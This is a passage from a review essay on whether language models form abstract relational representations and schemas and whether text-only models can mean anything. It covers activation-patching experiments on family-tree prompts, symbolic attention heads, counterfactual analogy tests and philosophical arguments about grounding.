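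The training task also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learned by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry found that Gemma-3 4B, a 2025 model, still scored near 0% after next-token training, even though the training data gave many other facts in both orders. They then trained it on statements preceded by a copy with blanks, so it had to work out the missing words. Accuracy rose to 45.0% for fictitious celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons between nonsense words.

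The blanks helped only if they sometimes covered A, the name that the reversed question asks for. When they never did, accuracy was 0% on every dataset tested. The model apparently must be trained to predict A from B, but not for every fact if the remedy of Ma and colleagues works as they describe.

Even successful training may not produce a single two-way fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations just before the answer and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. From the difference between two activations, a linear probe also couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model stores two separate entries. However, the two activations lead to different answers, Bob in one direction and Alice in the other, so they should differ even if the model retrieves both answers from a shared entry. The probe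 also couldn't have detected a nonlinear link.

It is less clear whether larger models do better. The GPT-3 results did not improve with model size, but those models are old, and the 2026 experiments with Gemma and the 1-billion-parameter model provide little evidence about today's largest systems. Testing those systems on famous facts wouldn't answer the question either, because their training data probably contains such facts in both orders. A proper test would train them on new facts in one order, then ask for the reverse without including the facts in the prompt.

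### Do models group relations by type?

France is related to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo. A model could represent this by giving both pairs similar vectors, as word offsets would. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, Gawin (2025) looked for groups of pairs with similar vectors in BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. The study used 3,600 concept pairs with three types of relation: categories (dog and animal), parts (wheel and car) and functions (stove and cooking).

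Gawin gave BERT each pair as two bare phrases and took the activation at a special token that BERT places before its input. A linear classifier identified the type of relation from this activation with 79% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance, about a third. Fine-tuning the whole model on the classification task raised accuracy to 90%.

The geometry changed much more. Gawin measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for every two pairs and compared the results with an ideal pattern in which pairs of the same type are alike and all others are different. The rank correlation rose from 0.04 before fine-tuning to 0.77 afterwards, close to the maximum of about 0.82. The maximum is below 1 because the ideal pattern has only two values and can't match a full ranking perfectly.

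Gawin concludes that pretraining doesn't produce abstract relational categories but that fine-tuning can induce them. The first claim is too strong, because a classifier could already read the type from pretrained BERT, even though the type had little influence on overall similarity. The second is unsurprising, because the fine-tuning task trains BERT to separate these same three types in this same vector.

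The 79% may also reflect the individual words. Functions often involve an activity, such as cooking, so a classifier could do well without representing how the two concepts are related. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, but comparing the result with static embeddings of the same words would help.

For current models, the result is only a warning that information can be readable from a model's vectors without organising them. BERT is tiny by current standards, learned mainly by filling in blanks and was given no sentence showing how the two concepts were related. Gawin leaves newer families such as Llama and Gemma for future work. GPT-J had usable formulas for getting from a subject to its object for many relations, without any fine-tuning on them, so pretraining can produce relational structure. But those formulas don't show that the model represents France and Paris as the same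 kind of pair as Japan and Tokyo.

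## Do models form schemas that carry over to new material?

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how British readers retold a Native American ghost story. They dropped unfamiliar details or replaced them with familiar ones, so canoes became boats. Bartlett concluded that people remember by fitting new material into schemata, patterns organised by earlier experience. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983 applies a similar idea to analogies. An atom resembles the solar system because electrons go round a nucleus as planets go round the sun. The relations are the same, even though electrons don't resemble planets. If a language model has a schema in this sense, it should handle a familiar structure just as well with names it has never seen. Researchers should also be able to change a name in the model's activations without changing the structure.

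### Three entities and two statements

Qin and colleagues, whose family prompt has served as an example since the first section, tested 11 open models from 2024 and 2025. These came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families and had between about 600 million and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt made two statements about three entities and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. The models had no special training for the task and saw no worked examples. The 14 settings belonged to four families:

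| Task family | Example statements | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Family trees | Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | Is Carol's grandmother Alice? |
| Orderings | Alice is taller than Beth. Beth is taller than Carol. | Is Carol shorter than Alice? |
| Signed interactions | Gene axs activates bpy. Gene bpy represses chh. | Does axs repress chh? |
| Equivalence | I is equivalent to II. II is incompatible with III. | Is III equivalent to I? |

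Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced ordinary names, so they weren't relying on associations with names like "Alice" or "Carol". But a model could pass this test without a schema, for example by storing only the words in order and interpreting them when the question appears. The researchers therefore had to change the activations to find out what they contain.

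### Putting Eve in Beth's place

Qin and colleagues call their method a mosaic experiment because it combines activations from different prompts. The main version has four steps:

1. Run the model on "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and save the activations at every token of the two statements, in every layer.
2. Do the same for "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona".
3. Replace the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve".
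4. Hold the combined activations fixed and ask the model a question.

Since information moves only forward through the text, the activations at the first "Eve" can depend on "Daisy has daughter" but not on Fiona. They might contain a tag that marks Daisy as Eve's mother, much as activations at a famous name contain stored facts about that person. Or they might attach the name "Eve" to a place in a family without specifying who fills the other places. The table gives the answers that four accounts predict. "Unstated" means the edited activations would not determine an answer.

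| What the activations contain | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag on each daughter naming her mother | Daisy | Unstated | Unstated |
| The words in order | Alice | Unstated | Unstated |
| Two separate mother-daughter links | Alice | Unstated | Unstated |
| One family with three places | Alice | Carol | Carol |
| **The models' answers** | **Alice** | **Carol** | **Carol** |

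The models answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in Alice's family. When asked for Eve's mother, Gemma-3-27B answered Alice, and Daisy was barely more probable than before the edit. The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the activations at the second "Beth" were unchanged. It had presumably attached the second "Beth" to the same place as the first, so when Eve was put in that place, she was linked to Carol too. When asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as one would expect if both names were attached to one place.

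The pattern was similar in every setting for every model that could do the task. Two further edits made simple word position an unlikely explanation. In one, the researchers swapped the activations at "Alice" and the first "Beth", so that each received the other's position signal. In the other, they took these activations from prompts where extra spaces had shifted the names. Neither edit changed the answers much.

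The question about Eve's mother gives the clearest evidence, because the rival accounts predict two different names. For the other two questions, they predict that the model has no basis for an answer, but models sometimes give one anyway. Qin and colleagues note that the models do not reliably answer "Unknown" when asked to compare Alice with Carol after being told only that Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol. Some of the answers naming Carol could therefore be guesses.

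### Name plus role

If a name and a place in the family are separate, the model needs some way to combine them. The simplest is addition. For a name n in a role s, Qin and colleagues propose that

a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s)

Here a is the activation at the name's token, and each term on the right is a vector. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first encoding the name and the second encoding the role. Let Alice be (5, 0), Carol (2, 0), the top role (0, 1) and the bottom role (0, 4). Then Alice at the top is (5, 1) and Carol at the bottom is (2, 4).

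The formula implies that moving anyone from the top to the bottom requires the same change. The researchers measured this change with a third person. They put Daisy at the top of one family and at the bottom of another, and subtracted:

δ = a(Daisy, bottom) − a(Daisy, top) = role(bottom) − role(top)

Daisy's name cancels out, so δ in the example is (0, 3). Adding it to Alice gives (5, 4), or Alice at the bottom, and subtracting it from Carol gives (2, 1), or Carol at the top. When Qin and colleagues made this edit in real models, the models generally answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles. This is a demanding test because δ came from prompts that mentioned neither of them. The exceptions were in the ordering tasks, perhaps because the edit didn't change copies of the original information in the tokens after each name.

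It is less clear what a "role" is, because in these two experiments a person's place in the family always matched the order in which the prompt first mentioned her. The role vector could mean something like "third person mentioned" rather than "granddaughter", with the family links stored at the words between the names. A prompt such as "Carol has mother Beth; Beth has mother Alice" would help to separate these possibilities, because it describes the same family in the opposite order. If the vector only tracks order of mention, the model still has a structure that accepts new names, but its roles are general-purpose labels that aren't specific to families.

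### Is the grandmother there before the question?

A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter as soon as it reads "Carol", or it could store the two stated links and combine them only when a question requires it. Qin and colleagues tested this with a donor prompt, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which differs from the original prompt in one word and makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the activations at "has daughter Carol" from the donor prompt into the original.

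If the model combines relationships as it reads, the copied activations should carry the information that Carol is Alice's sister. If it combines them later, the activations should carry only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts, and the model should still answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The models' answers mostly fit the second possibility.

Family trees had clear exceptions. When the researchers swapped the two prompts, taking the activations from the grandmother version, some of Gemma-3-27B's answers followed the prompt that supplied the activations, but its answer to another question followed the prompt that received them, even though the activations were identical. The edit also disrupted its answer about the link between Beth and Carol, which both prompts stated. Llama-3.1-70B had an exception even before the swap. Qin and colleagues suggest that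 models sometimes store a combined relationship as well as the separate links, but they don't know what determines which one a model uses.

### A false memory that works in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model with this organisation has to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name attached to that role. Attention can do both the name and role lookups if some key-value pairs map names to roles and others map roles to names.

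The model should also use the two kinds of pair in that order. To test this, the researchers removed information about names from selected keys and values by replacing them with averages over 100 prompts with different names. The model still performed well when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but not when the arrangement was reversed. The researchers then removed name information step by step from the remaining keys and values. In Gemma-3-27B, performance did not fall substantially until names remained in only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total.

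Using these locations, the researchers replaced the values that supply Alice's name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model then said that Beth's mother was Daisy, but still said that Alice's daughter was Beth. No single family tree fits both answers. To answer the second question, the model uses Alice's name only in the keys, which the researchers hadn't changed. The asymmetry resembles the reversal curse, but here it comes from editing the model's representation of information in the prompt, which models can normally use in both directions.

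The model handled yes-or-no questions differently. After the same pruning, 143 keys but only 16 values still contained name information. The model can apparently answer "Is Beth's mother Alice?" by finding both women's roles and comparing them, without retrieving either name. Consistent with this explanation, editing Alice's keys changed answers from yes to no and from no to yes.

The selected key-value pairs are enough for the task, but others can also do it. At some stages of the pruning, the discarded pairs also supported correct answers when the researchers tested them separately. This duplication may explain why some planted memories failed in the ordering tasks.

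The main limit of the study is its scale. Every prompt had three entities and two statements, and every name was a single token. Adding a name vector to a role vector may work less well in a story with thirty characters, because their roles would have to remain distinguishable. The relations were also familiar, unlike a structure that a model has to learn from a long random sequence in the prompt. Qin and colleagues always combined prompts from the same setting, so they didn't test whether a role vector from "taller than" also works for "older than", which would test more directly whether a schema carries over.

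### Attention heads that work with variables

Researchers had earlier looked for the components that apply an abstract pattern to new material. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found that after a model reads a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, a small number of attention heads produce a vector that represents the task. Adding this "function vector" to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the same task.

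Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a more complete mechanism in Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as "lamp river lamp", "stone quick stone" and "glass turn". The rule here is ABA, so the next word should be "glass"; under the other rule, ABB, it would be "turn". The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

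The researchers found three kinds of attention head:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. In "lamp river lamp", they attend from the second "lamp" to the first. They mainly pass on which position matched, and this marks the word as an A.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
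- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example, here "glass".

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in one and a B in the other. They copied the output of a single head from one prompt to the other and calculated

s = (other answer − original answer)after − (other answer − original answer)before

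where each answer stands for the model's score for that word before softmax. If the difference goes from −3 to 1, for example, s is 4. A head that encodes only the word "lamp" should have no effect, whereas a head that encodes its role should push the model towards the other rule's answer.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to remove almost all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same result. These experiments used only 20 prompts at a time, but they provide causal evidence that the model relies on the high-scoring heads. The symbolic induction heads were also largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores.

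The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason models reason better about some topics than others.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) found the same three stages in a Gemma model and in Qwen 3-4B, and tested whether they also appear in letter-string analogies. In one of these, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the model has to change another string in the same way. The most important heads in the second and third stages were the same as for ABA and ABB, but those in the first stage were different. So the models may identify roles in different ways for different relations, then reuse some general machinery. Performance was uneven. Given two examples in which the first letter changed to its predecessor, Gemma got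 that letter right in 23.6% of cases and an unchanged letter in 100%.

A network can solve the ABA task in other ways. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small from scratch. These networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the final activation. Depending on the rule, they rotated these parts so that the output layer could read the correct word.

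Li and Webb also trained some of the networks on data in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, so the networks could solve the training problems by memorising each word's role. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on new problems of the same kind, but an edit that swapped the roles almost never changed their answers. In networks trained on words that could take either role, the same edit worked 98% of the time. Good performance on familiar kinds of problem is therefore weak evidence of a schema.

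### What happens when the alphabet changes?

The best-known dispute about schemas in language models concerns letter strings. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people say "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. But alphabetical sequences are common on the internet, so GPT-3 could have relied on patterns in its training data.

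Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), changed the order of the alphabet and made some of the steps two letters long. GPT-3 did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved, and others made of symbols such as punctuation marks. Every prompt gave the new alphabet in full. On the simpler problems, people did about as well as before, while the models' performance fell sharply. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives average scores from this research of 75.3% for people, 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. On harder problems, which combined several changes, people also did poorly.

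The same study had mixed results on digit matrices, grids of numbers with one entry missing. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to another position hurt the models' performance but not people's. On analogies between stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered alphabets mainly test counting. To find the letter two places after "q" in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to locate "q" in the list and count forward. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it often used to look up letters' positions. Its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from people's, but it did significantly worse without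 code. Of GPT-4's errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

The experiment doesn't isolate counting. The prompt told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, so either the code or the written reasoning could explain the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. A problem that needs only the next letter shouldn't require much more counting than that. Still, Webb and colleagues are right that a model can fail one of these problems without lacking the ability to draw analogies.

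The letter tests also differ from the family prompts because they change the relation itself. In a new alphabet, the letter after "c" may no longer be "d", so the model has to read the relation from the prompt and then apply it to a string. Replacing Alice and Carol with random names leaves the meaning of "has daughter" intact. The digit matrices partly fit this explanation, since changing only the symbols did little harm. But the models did worse when the blank was moved, even though that doesn't introduce a new relation either. So the GPT models of 2022 and 2023 depended on familiar layouts as well as familiar relations.

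Newer results don't settle how much of this weakness remains. Lewis and Mitchell tested models' immediate answers and left tests of models trained for reasoning to future work. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3, a 2024 model, matched people on symbolic analogies that depended on the meanings of words, while two other models did not. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark of story analogies on which models did well when the stories were also similar on the surface but struggled when they shared only their structure.

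Current models do very well on at least one test of abstraction. In the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model. But the format has been public since 2019, so the score doesn't show how well a model would do on an unfamiliar format. *ARCANA* (2026) points out that researchers still have few systematic tests of analogies between distant real-world subjects, such as Gentner's analogy between the atom and the solar system.

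In a related test, described in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 100 logic-circuit problems in 15 equivalent ways. Every problem asked how many of a circuit's outputs would change if one input flipped. They report that accuracy and internal activations varied with the wording, and conclude that different wordings activate different schemas. But a longer or less familiar description could also make the same schema harder to apply. They also give a mathematical argument linking errors to a mismatch between schemas, but it assumes that the model's answers pass through a schema, so it isn't evidence that one exists.

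### Following the rules of an invented language

The altered alphabets gave the models at least one example of each change. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of a fictional language in ordinary English and asked models to follow them, without giving any examples of the output. The title refers to a 2021 description of language models as systems that put together likely sequences of words without regard to meaning. The study tests a strong version of that claim, that word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns explain everything models do.

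There were three kinds of rules. The first distinguished using a word as instructed from merely having seen it in the prompt. The second told the model to ignore a similarity in meaning that would normally matter. The third asked for translations that kept the relations in a sentence but changed its form completely. The researchers designed all the rules so that the correct output would be unlikely in ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, an OLMo model, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule, and nearly all the rules came in three wordings.

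For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. How often particular words occur together doesn't easily explain these results, since the rules often required unusual combinations. To produce those combinations, a model must have represented something about the instructions.

The study refutes a weak claim, though. An output that shifts toward following a rule can count as evidence even if the model breaks the rule elsewhere. The researchers also chose models partly because preliminary tests suggested the models would perform well enough to produce detectable effects. That is reasonable for showing that rule-following is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common or reliable rule-following is. The paper reports initial results from only some of the 14 planned rules. It also examines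 only outputs, so even an exact translation does not show whether the model represented the new language as a structure of roles or applied the instructions to one word at a time.

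## Can a model trained only on text mean anything by its words?

A model can put Eve in Beth's place in a family, or follow the rules of an invented language, without its vectors referring to anything outside the text. Philosophers disagree about whether such vectors can refer to the world, and mostly about whether a model can be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text.

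### The dictionary and the robot

The Chinese-Chinese dictionary from the first section illustrates an argument that Harnad made in 1990:

1. A system that has only symbols can explain each symbol only with other symbols.
2. For a symbol to mean something to the system itself, the system needs a connection between the symbol and what it stands for.
3. So the symbols mean nothing to the system itself. Any meaning they have comes from the people who interpret them.

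Harnad was criticising the AI of his time, in which programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would help by learning to recognise categories in sensory input, so that symbols could then name those categories. A language model is a neural network, but its input consists of tokens, so the first premise seems to apply to it too.

The second premise is more controversial, because people learn many words from definitions. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) calls this indirect grounding and argues that it depends on direct grounding through perception and action. A definition helps only readers who already understand the words in it. ChatGPT has many definitions but no directly grounded words to start from.

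The grounding problem applies only to content words such as "cat", which make up at least 95% of the vocabulary. Function words such as "if" have rules of use but no referents, so a model could in principle learn them from text alone.

Harnad also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. In the verbal version, a machine has to converse as a person would. In the robotic version, it must also perceive and act as a person would, and its words have to fit what it sees and does. He considers the verbal version insufficient because of John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument, in which a person who carries out a Chinese chatbot's program by hand gives the same answers without understanding Chinese. But nobody could become the robot by carrying out its program, because the robot also has sensors and motors.

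Harnad also claims that understanding a sentence feels like something and that ChatGPT has no such feeling. He admits that nobody knows why grounding would not be enough without that feeling. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave understanding and consciousness aside and ask only whether a model's states can be about the world.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and replies to one of them in the other's place. It has never seen a coconut, and nothing in the messages connects the word to the fruit.

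The argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. The octopus observes only the expressions. If it has no access to the intents, it can't learn which intent goes with which expression, however many messages it reads.

This premise is too strong if it means that text carries no information about intents. After "Watch out for that coconut!", a reply such as "Thanks, it just missed me" is more likely than "Delicious". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that form and meaning are hard to separate, because the patterns of language often follow the patterns of the world. In "veni, vidi, vici", for example, the verbs come in the same order as the events. However, text could carry a lot of information about meaning without determining what the words refer to.

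Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail visibly when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. By 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. This version is compatible with the success of language models, but it relies entirely on the intuition that a correspondent could reply perfectly and still mean nothing by its words.

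*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* also relies on intentions, but for a different reason. According to the paper, a sentence such as "Beth went to the bank" can express several things, and the speaker's intention determines which. Language models lack the necessary intentions, on this view, so their outputs have no meaning. But a model's activations can distinguish the two senses of "bank", so something inside the model may well select one of them. The question is then whether such a state could count as an intention, or could determine what the sentence expresses without being one.

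### What can a learner infer from assertions?

In 2021 William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith formalized part of this dispute mathematically. People generally try to say true things, so their assertions carry information about what expressions denote. If a reliable speaker says that Beth's mother is Alice, a learner can infer that "Beth's mother" and "Alice" denote the same person.

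Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with far better evidence than any real text provides. It can pick any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions denote the same thing there, and always get the right answer. The learner has to give every expression a representation. It succeeds if it can tell whether two expressions have the same denotation by comparing their representations, without asking anything further. They call this emulating the language's meaning.

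They proved that the learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same denotation in every context where it can occur. Simple arithmetic is one such language. To represent "2 + 2", the learner goes through all expressions in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same denotation. If the order starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the learner stops at "4" for both "2 + 2" and "3 + 1", so the two sums get the same representation.

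This method fails when the denotation depends on context, as with "x + 1" in a computer program. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some families of such languages, no algorithm succeeds on every member. Their proof uses languages with an expression like "n < m", where m is a fixed limit, possibly infinite, that the learner doesn't know. If m is infinite, the expression is true for every n. The learner can't confirm this by testing n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, because after any finite number of tests, m could still be a finite number higher than any it has tried.

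English is not strongly transparent. "I" and "here" denote different things depending on the speaker and place. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, but "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly" may be true while the same sentence about Clark Kent is false. So the guarantee for transparent languages doesn't cover English. But the impossibility proof doesn't show that English is unlearnable, because it concerns specially constructed languages and requires the learner to be right in every case. In 2022 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, including Merrill, trained language models on artificial languages and found that the models learned equivalences between expressions well under strong transparency and less well when denotations varied with context.

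Emulation is also weaker than reference. A learner that groups "2 + 2" with "4" has learned that they denote the same thing, but not what that thing is. The same equalities would hold if "1", "2" and "3" denoted the first, second and third letters of the alphabet and "+" meant moving along it. So even the positive result would not satisfy Harnad.

### Meaning as a role among other states

In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill questioned whether meaning requires reference. They defended conceptual-role semantics, in which the meaning of a state comes from its relations to other states. For example, a state means "grandmother" if it leads from "Alice is Beth's mother" and "Beth is Carol's mother" to "Alice is Carol's grandmother", and plays the right part in many other inferences. A model trained on text could have states with such roles. The family-tree experiments in the previous section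 are evidence that some models do, at least for simple relations.

Relations to other expressions may fully capture the meaning of some words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for logical terms such as "and", although they leave open whether to call it reference.

They reject the theory for most other words, because many different things can have the same pattern of relations. Some models arrange their vectors for the days of the week in a circle. The same circle would fit seven people around a table, so the pattern alone doesn't make the vectors about days. Adding more relations, such as which days are working days, would exclude these people. But the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that structure alone constrains what it describes very little. Any set with enough members has relations that form the required pattern, though they may be very artificial.

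A supporter of conceptual roles could say that artificial relations don't count, but would then need a reason that goes beyond the structure. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) also object that human concepts get their roles partly from perception and social practice. This explains how people acquired the roles, but it refutes the theory only if a role's origin affects its meaning, which Piantadosi and Hill would deny.

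### Reference through causes and functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that origins do matter, and that a text-only model can have the right ones. In the final version of their paper, from 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to refer to something:

1. The state has a suitable causal connection to the thing and carries information about it.
2. A process of selection, such as evolution or learning, gave the state the function of carrying that information.

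Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but it has no function, so it can't misrepresent anything. Some neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They respond to edges in what an animal sees, and evolution selected them because they do. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene because it has failed to perform its function.

A language model is connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human thought often depends on similar indirect connections. For example, most people can think about enriched uranium only because they heard or read about it from others. A model trained on what those people write is connected to uranium in the same way, with one more step.

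The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, success means predicting the next token. If an author wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct prediction, even though the capital is Canberra. So pretraining seems to select states for tracking text. In post-training, developers also reward true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a 2026 commentary on the paper that some internal states then persist because the information they carry helps the model give true answers. These states have acquired a function that involves the world, so a false answer counts as a misrepresentation, not only a bad prediction.

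Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that pretraining may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where tracking the state of the board helps predict the next move. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also proposed that a few worked examples in a prompt could set a standard of truth for a single task.

### Why images and robots may not help

On this account, training on images may not be enough to ground a model's words. CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, learned to match images with their captions, which linked its vectors for words to its vectors for pictures. Many researchers would call this grounding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in the training that would select CLIP's states for being accurate about the world, because success only means finding the caption that came with the image.

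They make the same point with an imaginary brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model trained to predict these recordings would have extremely rich sensorimotor grounding, but it would still be predicting recordings of other beings' contact with the world, much as a language model predicts their sentences.

Connecting a language model to a robot body doesn't automatically help its words mean anything either. In the 2022 system SayCan, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The researchers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's actions gave the model's internal states no new function. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from combinations of images, language and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider these more interesting because training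 selects at least some of their states for helping to choose successful actions.

One weakness of the argument about post-training is that raters reward answers they believe to be true. If all of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". When the raters are right, a state that tracks the facts leads to the same rewards as one that tracks the raters' opinions, so the training history doesn't determine which of the two the state has the function of tracking. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that post-training gets its connection to the world from human raters and really selects for adequate language.

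The same problem makes it harder to treat CLIP differently. A caption usually describes its image correctly, just as a rater usually prefers the true answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers tell raters to judge truth, but then their argument would depend heavily on those instructions. Verifiable rewards may provide a better case. When developers reward a model for code that passes a test, the reward depends on what happens when the code runs, regardless of what anyone believes about it. That would give the model a function concerning programs, though not one concerning uranium.

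### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. People connected words to the world through perception, action and social practice, and a model learns patterns in the texts they wrote. In their view, it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. A human reader then interprets the output as a claim about a city.

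They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the connections between them, to compare how people and models reach claims about the world. An answer is sound in a situation h if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A hallucination is a claim that a reader would take from the model's output but that a well-informed person could not draw from reliable texts. Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated when it invented a refund policy that the airline's documents didn't support. By the same definition, a customer-service chatbot's correct answer about Python is also a hallucination if the company's documents don't cover programming.

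This condition concerns support from texts, so it doesn't establish that models lack grounding. That claim comes from another part of the diagram, where Floridi and colleagues draw an arrow for experience that links people directly to the world but leave it out of the model's route. The diagram makes their position clear but can't prove it, because someone who accepts indirect reference would draw a different diagram.

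They also claim that the lack of grounding makes hallucinations inevitable, since the model can't check its words against the world. But people with full sensory experience also repeat falsehoods about places they have never visited. How often a model errs depends on its training and the sources it can consult, so errors alone are weak evidence about reference.

The argument from testimony is the main challenge to the borrowed-grounding view. Someone who has only read about Paris also depends on other people's contact with the city. Floridi and colleagues could answer, as Harnad does, that this reader has seen other cities and can use that experience to understand the text. They discuss a similar idea from the philosopher Guy Dove, who argues that language lets people think beyond their own experience but that this ability has an embodied foundation.

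Floridi and colleagues don't think cameras and robot sensors are enough, because a system that uses them still processes digital representations rather than direct experience. But the optic nerve also sends the brain a coded signal, so they need to explain why an eye provides contact with the world and a camera does not. Their explanation relies on human experience, which they think no current system has.

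In 2024, Reto Gubelmann argued that post-training brings models into the practices in which people correct each other's use of words, and that taking part in such practices is enough for meaning. Floridi and colleagues also reject this argument, because they think participants must be able to give reasons and take responsibility for what they say. Training adjusts a model's parameters when its output receives a low reward, but the model can't consider whether the criticism is fair.

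### Does intelligence need a body?

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) ask what grounding is needed for. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent values based on things outside the symbols, and intelligence as a combination of four abilities: having goals, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience.

In their view, a system without grounding can only predict, as language models do. To pursue a goal, an agent has to rank some situations above others, and a list of which symbols tend to follow which doesn't rank them. To understand causes, it has to act and observe what changes. To learn from experience, it needs feedback on which results were good. But a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this. Their example is an agent that tries to earn money online by selling code and data processing,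 compares the returns from each method, and asks a person for help only with steps such as identity checks.

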